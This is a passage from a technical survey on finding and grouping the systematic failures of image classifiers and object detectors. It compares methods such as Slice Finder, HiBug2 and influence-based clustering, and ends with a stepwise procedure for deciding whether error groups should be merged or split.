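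All five rows describe the same errors, so testing the network on more pictures of these kinds would not give us a reason to prefer one row. The number of patterns is fixed only in special cases. Suppose the network failed on pictures with only stripes and pictures with only a circle, but not on pictures with both. No single list of conditions would cover exactly these failures, so there would have to be two patterns. SpotCheck allows only sets of patterns of this kind.

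### Simplicity, cause and repair

Error data alone may not determine the number of failures, so an analyst needs another way to choose, such as preferring the simplest description. In the example, the two competing pairs each need three conditions, whereas the overlapping pair, "stripes" and "a circle", needs only two. But which description is simplest depends on the terms available. "Ties without people" is a single condition if the records state whether a person is present. Otherwise, the analyst has to list cats, teddy bears, shop windows and so on, and the one failure looks like many.

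Counting causes is more informative, but the causes are often unknown. An earlier study listed "ties without people" and "ties with cats" as separate patterns, although Plumb and colleagues note that the cat images are a subset of the images without people. If the network relies on people to recognise ties, the cats are just one case of the general failure. If a cat's presence itself makes the network less likely to report a tie, there is a second failure, and both may affect the same photographs.

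Failures in different groups can also share a cause. The network may miss cups in stadiums because there is no table nearby, in which case they belong with the cups in bathrooms. Or it may miss them because they are tiny, in which case they belong with the tiny ties of bus drivers. PlaneSpot could never return that second group because it embeds one class at a time. In the example with stripes and circles, even the training history gives no way to choose between the two pairs of patterns. Planting either pair means giving false labels to exactly the same pictures, so the networks would have identical training data.

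The planned repair sometimes determines how to group the failures. If a developer fixes all the striped pictures first, only circles without stripes remain, and these two groups match the answer key. Starting with the circles gives the other pair. A developer who plans to collect more photographs needs groups that differ in what to photograph, so ties on cats and ties in shop windows may deserve separate entries even if they fail for the same reason. Someone who only has to decide where not to use the network needs to know which images fail, but not how many separate failures they represent.

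### Slice Finder's preference for broad descriptions

Some methods have a built-in preference for general or for specific descriptions. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which searches tables of data for conditions under which a model does badly. A candidate group, or slice, is the set of all examples that meet a list of conditions, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". Slice Finder compares the average loss $\psi$ on a slice $S$ with that on all remaining examples $S'$, and computes the effect size

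$$\phi=\sqrt2\,\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{S'}^2$ are the variances of the losses. An effect size of 1 means that the averages differ by about one standard deviation.

A slice qualifies if its effect size reaches a threshold $T$ and the difference is statistically significant. With only eight tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Slice Finder therefore starts with a fixed allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it each time a slice proves significant. This limits the expected number of false alarms to a chosen fraction of the expected number of findings. It sorts the qualifying slices by fewest conditions, then largest size, then largest effect. It also drops a slice if removing some of its conditions leaves a slice that qualifies.

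For example, in a model that predicts income from census data, the slice "male" has 20,000 people and an effect size of 0.28, while "doctorate" has 400 people and an effect size of 0.33. If the threshold $T$ is 0.25, both slices pass. "Male" ranks first because it is larger, and the search will not go on to men with doctorates.

This rule corrects the mistake about brown hair. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the accuracies in the earlier table give an effect size of 0.74 for brown hair and 0.06 for being a woman. At the threshold of 0.4 that Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, Slice Finder would return "brown hair" without testing the narrower slice of brown-haired women.

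The same rule can hide a narrow failure. Suppose the classifier is right on only 30% of brown-haired women and on 90% of everyone else. "Women" now has an effect size of 0.45 and "brown hair" 0.88. Both exceed the 0.4 threshold, so Slice Finder returns them and drops "women with brown hair", the only accurate description. Raising the threshold above 0.88 would recover it but miss the general failure in the original example, whose effect size is 0.74, so no single threshold works for both. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be hard to set, and provide a slider for trying different values.

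Slice Finder can return overlapping slices, so for the pictures with stripes and circles it would return "stripes" and "a circle". Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which must divide the data into parts that don't overlap. The tree would split on one feature first and produce one of the two competing pairs, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. Their accuracy measure pools the examples in all the returned slices and compares them with the pooled examples from the true slices. This measure would give every row of the earlier table a perfect score, so their experiments test whether a method finds the failing examples, but not whether it counts the failures correctly.

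They also compared Slice Finder with k-means clustering of similar examples. The clusters had average effect sizes near zero, and some were negative, which means the model did better on them than on the rest of the data. This supports the point that overall similarity need not follow a model's failures, although their clustering didn't use the model's errors, whereas PlaneSpot's does.

### Attributes for photographs

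Slice Finder assumes that the data already come with a value for every attribute, as in a census. Photographs rarely do. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, have people list the attributes that matter, for instance for road safety, and use CLIP to label every image. They then search all single attributes and pairs for the highest score

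$$0.95\,\frac{e_S-e_D}{e_D}-0.05\,\frac{|D|-|S|}{|S|},$$

where $e_S$ and $e_D$ are the error rates on the slice and on the whole dataset. The second term penalises small slices. Unlike Slice Finder, this search keeps a narrower slice alongside a broader one, and ranks it higher if its error rate is high enough to make up for its smaller size.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a classifier that was 94% accurate at recognising a person in 202,599 celebrity photographs. All seven top-ranked slices were people wearing a hat, each with one further condition: no beard, not smiling, female, young, no glasses, no goatee or not bald. The researchers explain all seven in the same way: the classifier treats the hat as the main object and outputs "artifact". An analyst who counted slices would therefore report seven failures where there may be only one.

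Still, one of the extra conditions, being a woman, matters. By the dataset's own labels, the error rate is 69% for women in hats and 44% for all hat wearers who are not bald. If nearly all the women in hats are not bald, the rate for the other hat wearers who are not bald is about 33%. The model therefore fails on hat wearers in general, but about twice as often on women. Slice Finder's rule would report hats but not the difference between women and men.

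Labelling errors can also lead to the wrong narrow description. CLIP labelled 7,393 images as women in hats, but only 2,947 were. The mislabelled images lowered the apparent error rate from 69% to 38%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated CLIP's precision from 60 images per attribute and used it to correct the rate to 61%. Before the correction, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, an attribute CLIP labels poorly.

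This kind of search finds only failures that the listed attributes can describe. The nine attributes for the celebrity photographs do not include hair colour, so a failure on brown hair would show up only through a listed attribute that tends to go with brown hair. If that attribute were gender, the search itself would produce the false conclusion about bias.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes, partly by comparing pairs of images, and then to label every image. The attributes include features of the background and of the whole image, such as lighting, which earlier methods often left out. The search discards slices with fewer than ten images. Otherwise, it removes a narrower slice only if the model being tested does better on it than on the broader slice it came from, which is close to the opposite of Slice Finder's rule. HiBug2's search would therefore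 keep brown-haired women as a slice if the classifier fails on them in particular. But if the classifier fails on everyone with brown hair, it will by chance do slightly worse on either the women or the men than on the whole group, and the search will keep that half too. The roughly 500 error slices HiBug2 found for CLIP are therefore not 500 separate failures.

Attributes can also come from the images themselves. *Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for models that locate objects. The tool cuts each image into segments, clusters the segments by their CLIP-type representations, and treats each cluster as a concept that may be present or absent near an object. Clustering segments instead of whole images suits scattered failures, because a tie on a cat and a tie in a shop window could both count as "tie, no person" however different the rest of the picture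 is. However, the clustering may split one concept into several, so concepts may need merging just as groups of images do. Users can merge two concepts by giving them the same name. They can also lower the number of clusters, but this makes every concept coarser.

| Method | Source of the attributes | When it keeps a narrower slice |
|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | Already recorded in the data | Only if no broader version qualifies |
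| Gannamaneni and colleagues | People list them, CLIP labels the images | If its error rate makes up for its smaller size |
| HiBug2 | A GPT model proposes them and labels the images | Unless the model does better on it |
| VCR | Clusters of image segments | If it is common enough; users sort the results |

Lists of attributes also leave out relations between objects. An image with the attributes "tie" and "cat" may show a cat wearing a tie or a cat asleep beside one, and the network may fail on only one of these. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a language model propose hypotheses about relations, use a model trained on images and text to find the matching objects, and test statistically whether the errors fit each hypothesis.

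## Tests for deciding whether groups belong together

A classifier's failures on ties worn by cats and ties worn by teddy bears may be separate, or both may belong to a general failure on ties without people. If the failure is general, the classifier should also miss ties in shop windows, which an analyst can test by showing it images of them. The analyst can also compare error rates across the groups or look for a shared cause. The same tests can help decide whether to split a single group.

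### One description, new images

The analyst writes one description that covers both groups, collects new photographs that fit it, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. Some of the photographs should resemble neither group. Otherwise the result only confirms the failures the analyst already knew about and doesn't show how far they extend. The analyst also has to choose the photographs by their content, without knowing which the classifier gets wrong.

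Plumb and colleagues ran a small version of this test when they rejected "tench without people" as too broad. The classifier made five errors on 40 web photographs of underwater fish, one on 40 of netted fish and none on 40 of fish held by people.

Fisher's exact test measures how strong this evidence is. If the kind of photograph made no difference, the probability that at least five of the six errors would be underwater is

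$$\frac{\binom{40}{5}\binom{80}{1}+\binom{40}{6}}{\binom{120}{6}}\approx0.015.$$

Underwater photographs are therefore probably harder than the other two kinds taken together. But splitting "tench without people" into two parts requires comparing underwater fish with netted fish. The classifier made five errors on the underwater fish and one on the netted fish, a difference that could easily be chance (two-sided p-value 0.20). With error rates like these, the analyst would need slightly more than 100 photographs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The classifier has no severe problem with netted fish, since 39 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy between 87% and almost 100%.

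Plumb and colleagues chose the three kinds after looking at a plot of the training images. Testing on separate photographs guards against patterns that exist only in the plot, as long as nobody changes the comparison after seeing the results. If any of the three kinds could have ended up as the odd one out, the probability of 0.015 should be roughly tripled. ImageNet consists of images from the web, so it may include some of the web photographs, and the classifier would do unusually well on those.

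### How often people's descriptions are correct

Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions on a larger scale, but for single groups, not merged ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO without planting any failures. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the four top-ranked groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of errors. Three participants described each group, and 136 of the 180 descriptions had enough matching images to test.

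| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's lead over random errors is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's is not (p = 0.38). Three people described each group, but the significance test treats their descriptions as independent, so the differences are less certain than the p-values suggest.

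People who describe what most of a random set of errors seem to share are right 35% of the time, perhaps because they recognise conditions that are hard for any classifier. Given this baseline, a correct description is only weak evidence that the group it came from was a good one.

Merging two groups just because one sentence fits both would also be a mistake. In this study, descriptions that fitted more images were not detectably more likely to be correct. All three participants agreed on 25% of groups, but this figure overstates their consistency because Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so.

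In a pilot study, participants could write any description they liked, and they often joined two kinds of image in one description, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Johnson and colleagues then changed the instructions to ask for a single concept. If an analyst's description contains "or", the group may be a wrong merge, and the analyst should test each half of the description on its own images.

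### How the search for images changes the result

To find images for each description, Johnson and colleagues ranked all images of the object by CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. Images found this way tend to be easy for the network, which detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues suspect that CLIP ranks clear, unobstructed views higher.

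They therefore compared each description's sample with those 100 images, so that both sets came from a similar search. When they compared the sample with all images of the object instead, the share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37%. It rose to 68% in a third version, which ranked images by whether they were closer to the description than to the object's name and compared the matches with all images of the object. PlaneSpot's descriptions were correct 49%, 41% or 67% of the time, depending on the version. Domino came first and random errors last in all three versions, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the judgment of whether any one description is correct.

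In a small trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on images that actually fit was 47% with the ordinary ranking and 30% with the alternative one. Changing the search alone made a 17-point difference, and a description needed a gap of only 20 points to count as correct.

A biased search is especially harmful for testing a merge, because the most important ties are those that resemble neither known group, and they may rank low because they are unusual. Searches that describe an absence are even worse. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that CLIP treats a sentence much like a list of words, so a search for "a tie without a person" may well return people wearing ties.

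The safest alternative is to sample images at random and sort them by hand. If 5% of them fit the description, the analyst has to look at about 800 to find 40. When that is too much work, several different searches are better than one. Johnson and colleagues also suggest building tools that look for images that contradict the description, which here would be images of ties without people where the classifier recognises the tie. Such images help the analyst find the limits of a failure, but they cannot be used to estimate accuracy because the search selects images the classifier gets right.

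### Error rates in the parts and between them

A merged description can pass the first test and still be wrong, because its overall accuracy is an average. Suppose an analyst collects 1,000 new photographs of ties without people and 1,000 of ties worn by people, and gets the following results.

| Kind of photograph | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ties on cats | 200 | 30% |
| Ties on teddy bears | 200 | 30% |
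| Other ties without people | 600 | 88% |
| *All ties without people* | 1,000 | 65% |
| Ties worn by people | 1,000 | 90% |

The classifier is 25 points worse on ties without people than on ties with them, so the merged description meets the 20-point threshold. But the classifier does almost as well on the 600 other ties as on ties worn by people. The absence of a person is not enough to make it fail, so the analyst should reject "ties without people". If the new photographs had shown only cats and teddy bears, the analyst would have measured an accuracy of 30% and been confident in the wrong description.

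The failures on cats and teddy bears may still belong together under a narrower description, such as "ties on animals and toys". To test this, the analyst needs photographs of ties on dogs and dolls. If the classifier fails on those too, the narrower description holds. If it recognises the ties, the two groups should stay separate for now.

Equal error rates are weak evidence for a merge. A model could have 30% accuracy on both tiny ties and ties hidden by fur for unrelated reasons. Equal rates are also hard to establish. With 40 photographs each of cats and teddy bears and about 30% accuracy on both, the margin of error on the difference is 20 percentage points either way. The analyst would need about 160 photographs of each to reduce it to 10 points.

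Groups with different accuracy can still belong together, because one feature can do more harm in some images than in others. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of zebras right in fog and 40% at night. The analyst suspects that low contrast causes both sets of errors, and the night photographs may have less contrast. Comparing photographs with the same contrast can test this. If accuracy at a given contrast is the same in fog, at night and behind a dirty window, the groups can be merged under "low contrast". If accuracy is still lower at night, darkness has some further effect, and night-time should have its own entry.

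The dirty-window photographs are useful in this comparison because they belong to neither of the original groups. Photographs of light fog and dusk are also useful because they show whether accuracy falls gradually between ordinary photographs and the failing groups or drops suddenly at some point. An analyst should choose these intermediate photographs by their content, because points between two islands on a t-SNE plot may be unrelated to either.

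### Changing the suspected feature

Error rates show where a classifier fails, but two groups with the same description can fail for different reasons. Editing the images tests a suspected cause directly. If a classifier misses a tie on a cat and a tie in a shop window, but recognises each tie once a person is pasted into the photograph, it was relying on people in both cases.

The cups in stadiums that Plumb and colleagues found are a harder case, because either the missing table or the small size of the cups could explain the errors. Cropping the photograph would make the cup larger but also remove the stadium, so it could not separate the two explanations. A better test starts with 100 photographs of cups on tables and makes three edited copies of each, one with a smaller cup, one with the table replaced by grass, and one with both changes. Suppose the results are as follows.

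| | Table | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Large cup | 95% | 88% |
| Small cup | 45% | 38% |

Shrinking the cup lowers the score by 50 points and removing the table lowers it by 7, whichever change comes first. Size is therefore the more likely cause of the failures in stadiums, so they belong with failures on other tiny objects, such as the bus drivers' ties, and not with failures on cups in bathrooms. If shrinking the cup had lowered the score only on grass, the cause would be the combination of small size and grass.

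Editing leaves traces, and the classifier may react to those. As a control, the analyst can use the same software to replace the table with a different table. If accuracy also falls by 7 points with the new table, the editing rather than the grass probably caused the original drop.

Showing that something can cause errors also doesn't establish that it caused the existing ones. The cup experiment shows that small size causes errors in edited photographs of tables. To test whether size also explains the stadium failures, the analyst should enlarge the cups in the failing stadium photographs while leaving the background alone. Some suspected causes, such as camera angle, are too hard to edit, so for these the analyst can only compare photographs that are alike in other respects.

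### Comparing influential training images

Two groups may also fail because of the same training images, for example a batch with wrong labels. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image $x$ would change if a training image $z$ counted slightly more during training:

$$I(z,x)=-\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means $z$ is harmful for $x$. With 50,000 training images, each test image has 50,000 such values, which together form its influence explanation.

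The method in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* compresses each explanation into a short list of numbers that approximately preserves the similarities between explanations, and then clusters the lists. An analyst can compare two groups by checking whether the same training images influenced both most. A variant returns the largest groups that satisfy rules set by the user, such as a maximum accuracy, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of groups.

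Shared influential images are most convincing when they show something specific, such as 30 cat photographs with a missing "tie" label. Similar influence explanations alone are weaker evidence. In the last layer, the gradient is the image's representation multiplied by its prediction error, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, so two images of the same class with the same wrong prediction tend to have similar explanations whatever caused the errors. The paper counts its groups' tendency to share a label as an advantage, but this complicates the test. The analyst should compare the two groups with a third set of errors that have the same correct class and the same wrong prediction.

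The same formula shows why two groups with no shared images may still have the same cause. Ties on cats and ties in shop windows have different representations, so different training images will tend to influence them, even if the network misses both because no person is wearing the tie. A failure may also come from a shortage of training images, and an influence function cannot measure the effect of images that were never collected. The estimates hold for small changes in a training image's weight and can be inaccurate for deep networks.

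### Retraining on one group

If two groups share a cause, adding images from one group to the training data might improve accuracy on the other. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment of this kind on two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers represented each network's misclassified images by their VGG-16 features and their correct and predicted classes, reduced these representations with UMAP, and clustered them with HDBSCAN. This produced 187 clusters for a 12-layer network and 177 for a ResNet20.

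One test is to retrain the network on the original training set plus 85% of one cluster, then measure its accuracy on the other 15% and on all the other clusters. This was done for each of the ten largest clusters, and the results were averaged over five random choices of the 85%. Accuracy before retraining was zero on every cluster, because the clusters contained only errors.

| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on the other clusters |
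|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

The researchers conclude that images tend to fail because of the same fault within a cluster and different faults across clusters. They attribute the improvement on other clusters to related faults that the retraining partly fixed.

A simpler explanation for that improvement is that a network makes somewhat different mistakes when it trains for longer or from a different random start. The original network got every test image wrong, so almost any change would get some of them right. The researchers report no control in which they retrained without images from the cluster, so the 28% and 30% may not reflect any shared repair. For all ten clusters, the 12-layer network's accuracy on the other clusters was between 27% and 29%, which fits a general effect of retraining. Shared repair is still possible, because each figure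 averages over more than 180 other clusters and one closely related cluster would barely change it. An analyst deciding whether to merge two groups needs the figure for that pair.

The higher accuracy on the same cluster also may not mean that its images failed for the same reason. The clustering used the correct and predicted classes, so a cluster might consist of cats that the network classified as dogs. Adding such images could make the network more likely to predict "cat" in general, which would improve accuracy on the held-out images even if they had failed for many different reasons. A fairer comparison would use other clusters of cats mistaken for dogs. In addition, 41% of the 12-layer network's errors and 61% of ResNet20's came from the original training set. If the ten clusters kept those images, part of each test set was also in the retraining data.

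Both problems are easy to control for. For example, an analyst could retrain a network three times and test it on new photographs.

| Images added to the training data | Ties on cats recognised | Ties in shop windows recognised | Images without ties labelled "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 3% |
| 200 assorted ties | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| 200 ties on cats | 75% | 60% | 5% |

Adding images of ties on cats improves results on the shop windows by 25 points, but adding any 200 extra images of ties would give 10 of those points. The remaining 15 are evidence that the two groups share something. The last column is a check on whether the network has simply become more inclined to answer "tie". If the figure in the bottom row had risen to 15%, that would be the more likely explanation. Repeating each retraining a few times would show how much the figures vary by chance.

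### Why a shared repair need not mean a shared cause

Even with good controls, one repair can fix two different problems. Suppose a network misses bus drivers' ties because the ties are only a few pixels wide, and misses ties on cats because fur hides the edges. Larger input images might help with both. A developer who only wants to know what to do next can put the two in one entry, since the same repair fixes both. But merging them would mislead someone trying to predict the next failure, who needs to watch for both small objects and partly hidden ones.

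Groups of failures with the same cause may not respond to the same repair. Suppose a network relies on people to recognise ties, and so misses ties on cats and in shop windows. Training it on photographs of ties on cats may only teach it that cats can wear ties, and it would get no better at recognising ties in shop windows. When repairing one group makes another worse, as with repairs that address only one of two shortcuts, the network has probably shifted from one misleading cue to another, and the groups should stay separate.

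Repairing many groups at once does not test whether they share anything. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained a person detector for one more pass on images similar to eight groups of its errors. Its mean average precision, a summary score between 0 and 1, rose from 0.754 to 0.788 with images chosen by their representations, and to 0.785 with images chosen by the groups' descriptions. As a control for extra training, they ran one more pass on the original data, which lowered the score to 0.727, so the choice of images clearly mattered. But the experiment cannot show whether any improvement in a group came from its own images or from another group's.

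Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. This score covers all bicycles, so it shows that the retraining helped, but not how much of the gain came from the partly hidden ones.

### Automated descriptions can hide a merge

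Writing descriptions and collecting images for every pair of groups is slow, so several recent tools automate part of the work. Yan and colleagues built one for object detectors, which mark the position of each object in an image. It represents each of the detector's false alarms and missed objects together with its surroundings, reduces these representations to ten dimensions with UMAP, and clusters them with HDBSCAN. They tried between two and ten dimensions and saw no significant difference in the groups.

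For each error, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, responds to a series of questions, some fixed and some written by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then writes an explanation of each error and summarises the explanations for the whole group. To keep mistaken explanations out of the summary, the tool uses only the most typical ones, up to 80% of the group. It also instructs GPT-3.5 to give only the most likely reason.

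Summarizing only a group's typical explanations makes the summary clear, but it removes the signs of a wrong merge. In one group, a car detector had mostly mistaken buses for cars, but some of the false alarms were trucks. The summary of the typical explanations mentions only buses, while a summary of randomly chosen explanations mentions both. Yan and colleagues prefer the first because it is more focused, but the second is more useful for deciding whether to split the group.

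Six experts rated the tool's descriptions. They agreed with 65%, were neutral on 21% and disagreed with 14%. These ratings measure whether a description seemed right to someone looking at the group, and the study by Johnson and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to whether it is right. Some descriptions were plainly wrong. One said a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when it had more likely detected only part of a dog because the towels and pillows covered the rest. LLaVA and GPT-3.5 are far weaker than current models, which may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a better model would still leave out the trucks if it followed the same instructions.

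The tool also lets users test their own ideas. One expert suspected that snow was a problem for the car detector, searched for it, and selected 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The tool calculated that 38% of the cars the detector reported were real and that the detector had found 27% of the real cars, which corresponds to only three correct detections.

The small number is partly a result of how the tool counts. It searches the written explanations, which only errors have. A correct detection joins the group if its representation is closer to one of the errors than the errors typically are to one another. A snowy photograph in which the detector found every car would therefore be left out unless it resembled one of the 13 errors. The result is only a reason to test the detector on new photographs of snow.

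### Automated tests of a description

Zhang and colleagues automate more of the testing. Once a language model has proposed a description, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", a second model answers whether it fits each object, correct detections included. The score is

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the values that the model computes for the two answers. If "yes" is ahead by 2, the score is 0.88.

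The method tests whether errors become more frequent as the score rises, rather than whether the error rate exceeds a threshold. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along them, and fits a line to errors against scores in each window. It accepts the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. Dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test. Very distant cars failed it because the trend was inconsistent, and there were too few examples to decide about cars severely hidden by trees. An analyst considering a merge also needs to be able to accept it, reject it, or conclude that there are too few examples to decide.

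The test can find a trend in random errors, and it can also miss a real failure. A window can contain as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and the detector makes two errors among them at random, the slope exceeds 0.2 in 40% of cases. The method also uses the steepest of many windows, which makes a false trend more likely. A real failure may show no trend if the scores barely vary, as when the second model gives every night-time photograph a score close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation, which addresses the problem of false trends. It did about as well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77).

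They compared the method with HiBug2 on errors that experts had sorted into groups with known descriptions. Of the ten objects that each method ranked highest for a group, 73% belonged to it for their method and 63% for HiBug2. Their method also returned only 102 descriptions, 74% of which were related to a known one, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. But they judged which descriptions were related using the same language model that had proposed many of the 102. "Related" is also a loose standard, because a description that is too broad or too narrow can easily be related to the right one. Zhang and colleagues mainly report the score for the top ten objects because the groups a method finds may split or merge the known ones, but that score doesn't measure whether a method draws the boundaries in the right place.

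### Changing concepts inside the model

Konforti and colleagues look for causes inside the model. They use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. They can change a predicted concept and check whether the predicted class changes, which is much easier than editing a photograph.

Their method clusters the errors by the predicted values of the most important concepts and returns keywords for each group. One group consists of land birds that the model mistook for water birds. The keywords point to size as well as the water in the background. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background alone is unlikely to explain the errors, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on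 water.

The method can also separate two causes of failure. In some groups, the model gets a concept wrong, as when it reads a handwritten 3 as a 2 and so gets the sum of two digits wrong. In others, it gets every concept right but still predicts the wrong class, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. Groups with different causes probably need different repairs, even if their images look alike.

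However, a concept chosen as a keyword may not cause the group's errors, because the method chooses keywords by how much changing a concept would move an image out of its group. A better way to compare two groups is to correct the same concept in both and count how many predictions become right. If correcting "medium size" fixes 70% of the errors in each group, misjudging size contributes to most of the errors in both. The model may still have misjudged size for different reasons, for instance because one group of birds is far away and the other is partly underwater.

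Konforti and colleagues also prefer small, uniform groups to complete ones. They argue that misclassified blond men may include distinct subgroups, such as young men and men with rosy cheeks, which one large group would hide. Keeping groups small avoids wrong merges but leaves the analyst with more groups to combine. The method also needs good concept labels and a model of this type. If the analyst trains such a model only to study an ordinary classifier, the causes of failure found in it may not be those of the original.

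### When to merge, split or wait

The order of the tests matters, because the cheap ones can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

1. **Check each group alone.** Look at images from its opposite ends, since clustering tends to merge small patterns, and measure the classifier on new images of each kind found there. Drop any kind on which it does about as well as usual.
2. **Write down the candidate descriptions before collecting more images.** For each one, note what it predicts for images that are in neither group. If two descriptions make the same predictions everywhere, no test on images can decide between them, and the simpler one will do. If the suspected feature could affect several classes, subtracting the class averages may reveal further groups to include.
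3. **Collect new images of each group, of the rest of the joint description, and of ordinary cases.** Use the same search for all of them. To detect a drop from 90% to 70%, about 60 images of each kind are enough in four cases out of five.
4. **Compare the error rates.** If the classifier fails on both groups and on the rest, merge them under the joint description. If it does well on the rest, reject that description, and try a narrower one on another set of new images. If no narrower description survives, keep the groups apart.
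5. **Test the cause if the decision depends on it.** Someone who only has to decide where not to use the classifier can stop at step 4. Someone planning a repair should change the suspected feature in both groups, and then retrain on one group with a control. Plan a single repair if the same change helps both. If it helps only one, plan two.
6. **Suspend judgement if the images are too few or the tests disagree.** Keep the groups separate and record the possible link. A wrong split usually costs some duplicated work, whereas a wrong merge can leave a failure that nobody is looking for. After repairing the first group, measure the second one again before starting on it.
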